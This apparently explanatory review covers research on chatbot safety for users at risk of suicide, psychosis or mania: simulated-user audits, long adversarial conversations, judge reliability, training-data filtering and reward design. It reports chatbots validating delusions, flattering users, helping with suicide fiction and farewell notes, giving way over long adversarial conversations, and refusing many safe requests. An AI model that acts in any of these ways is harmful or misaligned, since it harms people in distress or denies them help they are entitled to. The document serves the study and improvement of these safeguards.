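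A conversation can harm a user at risk even if every reply looks kind. Suppose a depressed user says that nothing will improve and that they have stopped seeing friends, and the chatbot replies that withdrawing is understandable. The user feels understood, withdraws further, becomes more hopeless and returns for more of the same. Reassurance can work in a similar way for someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder, because the brief relief strengthens the urge to ask again.

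Concerning behaviour was most common in conversations involving psychosis and mania and least common in those involving obsessive–compulsive disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 scored highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found trade-offs between the dimensions, so reducing one risk could increase another. For example, making a chatbot less agreeable might also make it more dismissive.

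A clinical reviewer objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that validation is not always a fault. Good therapy for psychosis depends on validating what a person feels, but a chatbot causes problems when it validates the belief behind the feeling. The reviewer also noted that most people would reassure a friend with obsessive–compulsive disorder because they don't know that reassurance can maintain the condition. SIM-VAIL therefore holds chatbots to a higher standard than most untrained people would meet. That seems reasonable for products that millions of people consult about their mental health, but failing to meet it is less serious than helping someone to hurt themselves.

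SIM-VAIL is also only partly about self-harm. Only one of its 13 dimensions covers self-harm directly, none of its five vulnerabilities is suicidality, and the simulated users were not allowed to ask about methods. It provides better evidence on how supportive conversations go wrong than on how often models encourage suicide.

#### Is there really a loop?

Scores for concerning behaviour tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply in those involving mania and psychosis. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), the conversations followed four patterns: the risk stayed low, rose gradually, rose early, or rose and then fell.

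A second reviewer pointed out that a rising score doesn't prove a loop, because a chatbot that escalated regardless of what the user wrote would produce the same curve. In response, the researchers added experiments that rewrote messages part-way through. An early intervention reduced concerning behaviour over the next five exchanges, which suggests that early messages influence later ones. But a language model instructed to seek a particular response still wrote the user's messages, so the experiments can't show that a person would be influenced in the same way.

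The same reviewer questioned how the first version of the paper handled conversations that ended early. The model playing the user could stop once it judged that the test had achieved its aim, and the researchers then used the last score for every remaining exchange up to the tenth. Ten exchanges in each of 810 conversations would give 8,100 scores, but only 6,367 exchanges took place, so about a fifth of the scores would have been copies. If conversations tended to stop just after a bad reply, the copying would exaggerate the rise. The reviewer was satisfied with the revised paper.

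### Harmful help beside a hotline number

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, which American and Chinese developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. Language models scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

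When Transluce tested the newer models through developers' APIs, it found that they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and that they connected people with human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The same simulated users talked to old and new models, so a change in users can't explain the improvement.

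Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that models increasingly urge someone to seek support and supply the harmful writing they asked for in the same reply. Older models were more likely to give the harmful material without expressing concern. The newer replies are an improvement, but a scoring rule that only checked for a hotline number would pass them.

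Transluce itself calls creative writing a grey area, and novelists and bereaved people have good reasons to write about suicide. Only seven of Transluce's 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are exploratory, so a high rate on one of them is evidence that models do something questionable, but not that it hurts anyone. A model could ask who the story is about before it starts writing, which would help the person at risk without inconveniencing the novelist much.

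#### Public chatbots and APIs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could compare their public chatbots with the APIs that most researchers test. The chatbots displayed banners with crisis resources, but were otherwise not generally safer than the APIs.

This seems to contradict Cantor and colleagues, who found Claude's public chatbot far more cautious than its API, but the two studies tested different things. Cantor and colleagues asked isolated questions. Some were openly dangerous, and a company's extra instructions and filters can recognise those fairly easily. A request for a short story looks harmless without what the person said earlier. The extra protection therefore probably works best against the most obviously dangerous requests.

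### Longer conversations

Ten exchanges is short compared with the thousands of messages that some people have sent to a chatbot. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models with a simulated user who persisted for much longer. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A safety classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

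The study counts messages from both sides, so "depth 11" is the model's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its fifty-first. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
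| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six replies. A test that stopped there would have found the decline but underestimated it, and a test of single replies would have missed it.

As conversations went on, the model's replies kept getting worse even though the classifier labelled more of the user's messages safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They also caution that a user can pursue a harmful goal through messages that a classifier labels safe.

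These percentages can't be applied to self-harm, because neither request concerned it. The simulated user was also deliberately adversarial and never gave up, unlike most people in distress. The same model played both sides, only one classifier scored the results, and all three models are small compared with those behind the leading chatbots. The results still suggest that in conversations about self-harm, also, a safe first reply is weak evidence that the fiftieth will be safe.

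Models don't always become less safe as a conversation continues. Developments Today's *Researchers tested whether leading chatbots escalate or defuse apparent psychosis* describes a study by the City University of New York and King's College London in which a simulated user showed symptoms of psychosis. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the safest of the five models, became more cautious as the conversation went on. But more caution isn't always better care, since a model can also withdraw from the user, as Judd and colleagues found. Tests of long conversations therefore need to record both whether the model gives in and whether it withdraws.

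Conversations designed by clinicians point to similar weaknesses. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports on a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The six models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but subtle signs less well. Mpathic's co-founder said that advice tends to get worse in long conversations. AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on improving their models, so it has an interest in finding problems. OpenAI has tried to keep earlier warning signs from being lost by using safety summaries, which carry relevant context forward.

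### How realistic the simulated users are

Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told them to write more like their personas and to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

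Clinicians in the validation study gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health problems, but only 3 for how they communicated. Their main complaint was that the users repeated themselves, which the developers have since tried to reduce by giving them a memory of what they have already said.

The simulated users also didn't reliably follow their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the persona 72% of the time, and in most of the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than intended. Ratings of openness about suicidal thoughts matched only 36.5% of the time, when random labels would match about a third of the time because there were three levels. This is a serious weakness, because people who hide their suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise and a test needs to include them on purpose.

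SIM-VAIL scored higher on realism than VERA-MH, but this doesn't show that its simulated users are more lifelike, because the two groups of clinicians rated different things. SIM-VAIL's 27 clinicians rated single exchanges, giving the simulated users' messages an average of 4.14 out of 5, whereas VERA-MH's clinicians read whole conversations. A message can be plausible by itself but unrealistic when the user has already made nearly the same complaint three times.

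Clinicians may not be the best judges of how realistic simulated users are, because they know how patients talk in a consulting room, and people may write very differently to a chatbot at night. Transluce used a better source to make its simulated users more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic analysed their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. Other researchers avoid simulation by giving models the real transcripts of people who say a chatbot harmed them, although those people may not be typical.

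SIM-VAIL's simulated users write realistically, but their behaviour isn't necessarily typical. Their instructions were to steer the conversation towards a particular harmful response without revealing that aim. Some real users persistently seek reassurance or agreement, but others change the subject, accept advice or log off. Testing each model with the same simulated user and aim makes models easy to compare, but it probably makes failures more frequent than with ordinary users.

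### How far to trust the judges

Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are right. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but only 0.49 between their automated judge and the clinicians. Two models may make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

The figure of 0.49 is less discouraging than it looks, because the correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was just 0.41. Suppose that each clinician's rating combines a view that all clinicians share with some personal variation. Even a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would then have a correlation with a single clinician of only

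√0.41 ≈ 0.64

If both published figures compare single ratings, the judge's correlation with the shared view would be about 0.49 ÷ 0.64, or 0.77. That is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of conversations, but not to decide whether a particular reply was dangerous.

Judges may also favour models from their own family. A reviewer of SIM-VAIL observed that Claude, the main judge, consistently rated Claude's replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. This may have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 come first, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, as the same model also had the highest score in Mpathic's test. In VERA-MH, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians most closely when judging its own replies, but the other judges' results on those conversations were similar, so GPT-4o's replies may have been easier to rate. The validation study recommends pooling several judges.

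### From hard cases to ordinary use

None of these tests measures how often chatbots fail the public. Nine in ten of VERA-MH's personas are at some risk of suicide, and Transluce chose many of its users because they were difficult. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) similarly argues that most evaluations concentrate on emergencies and leave the full range of mental health conversations poorly understood.

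To estimate a real failure rate, researchers would need to know how common each kind of conversation is. The overall rate is the sum, over all kinds, of how common a kind is multiplied by how often the model fails in it. The mix can even change which model looks safer. Take two imaginary models:

| | Fails when risk is open | Fails when risk is hidden | Overall, if half the cases are hidden | Overall, if a tenth are hidden |
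|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Model B | 6% | 20% | 13% | 7.4% |

Model B would do better on a test with equal numbers of each case, but Model A would fail fewer people if most of them spoke openly. SIM-VAIL's results suggest that rankings could change like this in practice, because the chatbots had different weaknesses. Grok's scores rose especially with mania, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did particularly badly when users sought dependence or romanticised their distress. Separate results for each kind of user are therefore more useful than a single ranking.

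Transluce has published a dataset on how people use ChatGPT and Claude to talk about mental health, which could supply some of the missing proportions for those two products.

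## Experiments on training data

Tests can show that a model stereotypes a group or encourages self-harm, but not whether it learned to do so from its training text. To find out, researchers change the text, train a model on the changed version and compare it with a model trained on the original. They can remove harmful text, add text to counterbalance it, or rewrite or label it so that the model learns what is wrong with it.

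Nearly all of these experiments concern toxic or prejudiced language, not self-harm. The models are also small because pre-training is expensive. The largest model pre-trained for the studies below has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots have.

### Removing harmful text

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. C4, a collection of web pages on which Google trained its T5 model, excludes every page that contains a word from such a list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what this had removed. The list cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, and the removed pages held about a fifth of the text.

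In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% were in groups of largely sexual pages. Other groups covered medicine, health, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of these removals were therefore probably what the filter's designers wanted, but a sizeable minority were pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

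The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A statistical model estimated each page's dialect from its wording, so these figures don't measure the writers' race. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African American English.

Dodge and colleagues didn't train models with and without the missing pages. Later that year, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions filtered further with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the pages. It reduced the chance of at least one toxic response in 25 continuations of a harmless prompt from 44% to 17%.

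But the filtered models became worse at predicting text about women and minority ethnic groups. The standard measure is loss, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. The original model had almost the same loss for text about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414). Filtering raised both, but it raised the loss for text about women more. Among the ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. The strictest filter left much less text to learn from, which might explain why the model got worse overall but doesn't easily explain why it got worse for some groups more than others.

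Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They tested four detoxification methods. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, and the other three were applied while it generated text. A method that steers activations roughly doubled the model's perplexity (another measure of how badly it predicts text) on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned identities such as gay or Muslim.

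Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American English often mark it as toxic. A lot of real abuse also targets minorities, so words like "gay" appear in many toxic comments, and a classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. If developers try to reduce insults by deleting whatever the classifier flags, their model learns from less text about gay people, including text that gay people wrote about themselves.

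The same fault can distort the results of these experiments. In Welbl and colleagues' study, Perspective API scored some of the strictest model's outputs as probably toxic, and about 30% of those contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from the strongly detoxified models to be harmless. A developer who kept trying to lower the automatic score might have mainly removed mentions of gay people from the model's writing.

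### Filters since 2021

Later work suggests that the problem persists, although its size depends greatly on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each filter removed. All five filters that target harmful language removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group.

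Some of the gap reflects pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation removed most often among Western women. The study didn't cover sexual orientation, and the researchers didn't train any models on the filtered text.

The two remaining filters select pages that resemble a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. Developers can't rely on them to remove abuse. One discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

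It is hard to know how much of this applies to current commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about their filters. The reports they reviewed for Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention any filtering of harmful text.

### Adding sentences with the group swapped

Counterfactual augmentation keeps the original text and adds a copy of each relevant sentence with the gender or group changed. For "The nurse finished her shift", the copy is "The nurse finished his shift".

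Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with "her" and 10 with "his". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped brings the total to 100 of each. A model that learned only from these sentences would give "her" a probability of 0.9 before the change and 0.5 after.

This works for the nurse because the sentence is just as plausible either way. Many sentences are not:

| Original | Copy | Result |
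|---|---|---|
| The nurse finished her shift. | The nurse finished his shift. | Plausible |
| American women gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920. | American men gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920. | False |
| Gay couples could not marry in Texas before 2015. | Straight couples could not marry in Texas before 2015. | False |
| He came out to his parents as gay. | He came out to his parents as straight. | Makes little sense |

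A program that swaps words automatically would produce all four copies. The false ones would teach a model to ignore real differences in how the law has treated people. Wang and colleagues' benchmark on difference awareness tests for this mistake. A developer could exclude sentences about law, history or medicine, but someone would have to decide which ones to exclude.

Swapping groups also works much less well for hostility than for loose associations between groups and jobs. Changing "gay people are sinful" to "straight people are sinful" would add another insult to the training data, although the model might then treat the two groups more equally.

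### Adding text by and about LGBTQ+ people

Developers can also add real text about a group to the training data. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) tested this for LGBTQ+ people. To measure the result, they first asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and sorted the answers into 182 statements. They then combined these with names, pronouns and nine identities to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence applies the stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person or group and the other applies it to a straight or cisgender (not transgender) one.

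The scoring follows CrowS-Pairs. A model with no preference scores 50, and one that more often favours the sentence about LGBTQ+ people scores higher. All 20 models scored above 50, with an average of 66.5.

The researchers then trained 16 of the models further, making one version of each with about 119,000 news articles on LGBTQ+ issues and another with 4.3 million tweets. The average score fell from 66.49 to 57.22 after training on the news articles and to 49.52 after training on the tweets.

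The second figure is close to the ideal of 50 because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. After training on tweets, half the models scored above 50 and half below. BART-base still scored 70.31, while GPT-2 XL had dropped from 66.15 to 36.73, meaning it now assigned the stereotypes a higher probability for straight and cisgender people. The average distance from 50, calculated from the published scores, is more informative. It fell from 16.5 points to 9.2 with news and 7.5 with tweets, so the advantage of tweets was smaller than the average scores suggest.

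Felkner and colleagues think the tweets worked better because members of the community wrote them. That is plausible, but they chose tweets by hashtag, including hashtags of campaigns against anti-transgender laws, and didn't know who wrote them. The tweets' supportive content may matter as much as their authorship. Smaller groups, such as nonbinary and asexual people, also benefited much less.

A more basic limitation is that the test measures only whether a model treats groups differently. A model that assigned equal probability to "gay people are sinful" and "straight people are sinful" would score 50, whether both probabilities were high or low. A developer would need to read the model's writing to find out whether it had become less hostile.

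### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept much of the information in harmful text but changed how their model encountered it. They gave web pages a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the collection. They made four additions to the safe text:

- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as educational material, such as a lesson or a conversation between a parent and child. A page about lynching postcards, for example, became a conversation about racism.
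- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- The dialogues also became articles about the ethics of the request, which the researchers call moral education.
- A special marker, inserted at random points in unsafe text, labelled it as potentially unsafe. When the finished model writes, a search procedure drops the continuations that are most likely to lead to this marker.

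The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. The table shows this rate as the researchers added each kind of text.

| Training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus markers and the search procedure | 8.4% |

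Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, the filter was so strict that a page could lose its score of 0 for a mild swear word or a passing reference to alcohol, so the result is weak evidence about filters that remove only the worst pages. The researchers also added the other kinds of text in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how well each would work without the earlier ones.

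All these figures come from models that had ordinary safety training and then further training on school mathematics problems. After the safety training, every version complied with almost no harmful requests, but the model pre-trained on the original web text complied with many more after the mathematics training. Changing the pre-training text mainly made the effects of safety training last longer. The marker also worked much better when the researchers introduced it during pre-training. When they introduced it only afterwards, the attack success rate was about 30%.

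The changes had little effect on general ability. Average scores on nine standard tests were 42.8% after training on the original text and 42.9% after training on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear, because Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in their introduction but report no such increase in their results.

### When toxic text makes correction easier

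In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 and varied how much text they added from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

The table compares the model trained on no 4chan posts with the one whose training text was 10% 4chan posts. The prompts come from ToxiGen, a set that includes hostile statements about 13 groups, among them ethnic and sexual minorities. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

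| Correction after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Without correction, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic. With every kind of correction it was less toxic than the other model, although the difference was small for prompting and for training on example answers. Under steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

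The proposed explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in its activations, so some concepts must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement of *i* = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all *j* other than *i*

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions for the two concepts, each of length 1. The result is 0 if a concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares a direction completely. In a very small artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity is rare in the training text, it may overlap with unrelated concepts, in which case suppressing it will damage them too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could detect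 toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of the Olmo model trained on 4chan data.

Steering raises a model's loss on ordinary web text, and the best score in the table came with the highest loss. Under strong steering, the 4chan model's loss rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. Medium steering allows a fairer comparison because it gives the 4chan model a similar loss, 2.85. Its ToxiGen score was then 8.19, less than half the other model's 19.82. But on a second set of prompts it had no advantage, scoring 14.28 against the other model's 13.33.

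The scores also came from Perspective API, so a model could improve its score by avoiding the subject of gay people, and loss on ordinary web text wouldn't reveal that. Anyone using this method to reduce prejudice should measure how well the corrected model writes about the groups concerned.

### Reconciling the two experiments

Maini and colleagues clean up harmful text before training a model on it, whereas Li and colleagues add it unaltered. Both results suggest that a model needs to learn something about harmful text for later safety measures to work well. They also fit with Welbl and colleagues' finding that filtering lowers toxicity. Welbl and colleagues measured the toxicity of what a model writes when it continues a text, and on that measure Li and colleagues' uncorrected model was also less toxic when trained without 4chan data. The disadvantage of clean text appeared when researchers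 tried to correct a model or asked it for something harmful.

The difference matters in practice if the correction fails or someone removes it. Before any safety training, Maini and colleagues' model complied with 11% of harmful requests, compared with 44% for the ordinary one. Li and colleagues' model starts out worse than an ordinary one and depends on later correction. A company that runs its own chatbot can apply that correction to every reply, but people who download an open-weight model can leave it out. Rewriting therefore seems safer for open-weight models, at least until someone compares a model trained on raw harmful pages with one trained on rewritten versions of the same pages.

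### Self-harm text

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes or rewrites self-harm text in pre-training data and then measures how often the model encourages self-harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) proposes filters for several kinds of harmful web content but leaves training a model on the filtered text to future work. In the closest experiment, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, further training on small, ordinary-looking datasets made models more likely to recommend self-harm. That experiment added text instead of removing it.

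Removing self-harm text could easily remove helpful text too, because people who describe their recovery have to say what they recovered from, and a prevention charity has to mention suicide. Under Maini and colleagues' scoring rules, a brief mention of self-harm without details scores 3, the same as a prejudiced remark about a social group, and encouragement of self-harm scores 4. A filter that kept only pages scoring 0 would therefore probably remove most recovery stories and prevention advice along with the encouragement. Automatic scoring also introduces mistakes. One model the researchers tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, partly for "suggestion of self-harm".

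A model trained on little text about self-harm might also be worse at recognising it. Li and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity. If the same is true of distress, filtering could make models worse at detecting indirect signs of risk, which chatbots already do poorly. Gay and transgender teenagers might be harmed most, because a page about their mental health could trigger one filter for its subject and another for the words it uses to describe them.

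Rewriting would keep more of this material, but a model that learns to refuse whenever self-harm comes up may also withdraw from people who disclose it, as the model in Judd and colleagues' study tended to do. An experiment on self-harm text would therefore need at least three versions of the same collection: one unchanged, one without any mention of self-harm, and one that removes encouragement of self-harm but keeps material on recovery and prevention. Researchers could then train a model on each version and compare how often the models encourage self-harm and how well they support someone who talks about it.

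## Experiments on rewards and fine-tuning

Developers address self-harm more directly in post-training. They first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. These ratings strongly influence whether a chatbot questions or agrees with a distressed user.

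### Training on human preferences

Most ratings start as comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to mark each one consistently. The method has three steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same message, and people rank them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts those choices.
3. They train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

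The second step usually assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In the third step, training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures drift from the old model. Each reply the new model writes has a new probability and an old one, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of their ratio, new over old. It is 0 if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training a chatbot to maximize the reward model's score without limit would produce strange replies that are rated too highly.

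Suppose a user writes that their friends would be relieved never to hear from them again. In 90% of its replies, the starting model asks what happened, and in the other 10% it agrees that some distance might be best. Raters found the reply that agreed warmer, so the reward model scores it 2 points higher. The best solution to the formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of agreeing rises from 10% to 45% with β at 1, and to 86% with β at 0.5. A stronger penalty, meaning a larger β, would keep the chance closer to 10%, but the bad reward would still raise it.

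People often like being agreed with, and raters see the reply but not what happens to the user later. Raters can also miss practical problems. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI report that some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those with an American suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

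### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because it had made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A chatbot that reinforces negative emotions could be bad for someone who already feels hopeless.

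OpenAI weights and combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changing the weights of the reward signals can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives 0.7 to a reply that questions a distressed user's belief and 0.4 to one that agrees, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the questioning reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.44. If the weights are equal, the agreeing reply does, by 0.60 to 0.50.

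OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the sycophantic update. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it measured approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would look better. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

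This is good evidence that a major developer can release a model with this fault, but weaker evidence about the cause. The update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one without, would show how much that signal contributed.

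### Constitutional training

Developers can rely less on human raters by writing down what a good reply looks like and having a model apply that standard. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022, using a short list of principles as the standard. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two replies better fits a principle. The researchers train the reward model on these choices instead of human judgements about harm, though people still judge helpfulness.

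Crowdworkers compared the constitutional model with one trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm, and judged the constitutional model less harmful. It was also far less evasive, usually explaining its objection instead of just declining. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two harmless replies, so evasion counted against a model. The comparison didn't count how often each model refused safe requests, so it isn't strictly a test of over-refusal.

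With too much training, the constitutional model sometimes became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative messages. Rewarding a model for sounding caring can therefore lead it to repeat stock phrases, which someone in crisis would probably notice after a few replies.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues thought that principles such as choosing the less harmful reply left too much to the model's discretion. Their method breaks the standard into simple statements about a reply, for example that it contains an apology, that it judges the user, or that it supplies what the user asked for. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the training reward adds these estimates to an ordinary score for helpfulness:

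total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φ terms are probabilities from the grader, and each w is a weight. The researchers chose the weights so that an ideal reply scores higher than a flawed one, and a flawed one scores higher than a reply with forbidden content. People had to label only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

Under the rules, the ideal reply to most forbidden requests is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. When someone asks for methods of self-harm, the model should still decline, but with an empathetic apology that acknowledges how the person feels.

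The researchers trained three versions of a large model: one on helpfulness data alone, one with human ratings of safety added, and one with the rules added. Team members then rated the replies without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
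| Plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The version trained on human safety ratings was the safest but refused about 15% of safe requests. An earlier attempt with human ratings refused every safe request in the test, which gave it a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the refusals to a shortage of examples in which raters had marked down an unnecessary refusal.

Whether the rules did better overall depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it gives equal weight to harmful replies and unnecessary refusals, which few people would accept for conversations about suicide. On a separate set of requests that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, the rule-trained model gave forbidden content about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human safety ratings and 31% for the one trained only on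 helpfulness.

The human-rated test also had 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a brief refusal, but none that called for the empathetic refusals used for self-harm. In automatic tests, the researchers found that their default training taught this empathetic style poorly. Using roughly four times as many prompts that called for it improved the results, with no loss elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they measured style by checking whether a reply contained the right elements, and no clinician judged whether the replies would help anyone.

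### Safe completions

Refusal training mainly teaches a model which requests to turn down. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes safety depend too much on how a request sounds. In their example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same dangerous technical details, refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the other.

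Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the content of the reply instead. A reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, each between 0 and 1, and its reward is

r = h × s

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and offering safe alternatives. If someone asks for something dangerous, a complete answer might have h = 1 but s = 0, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that declines, explains why and offers other help might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6.

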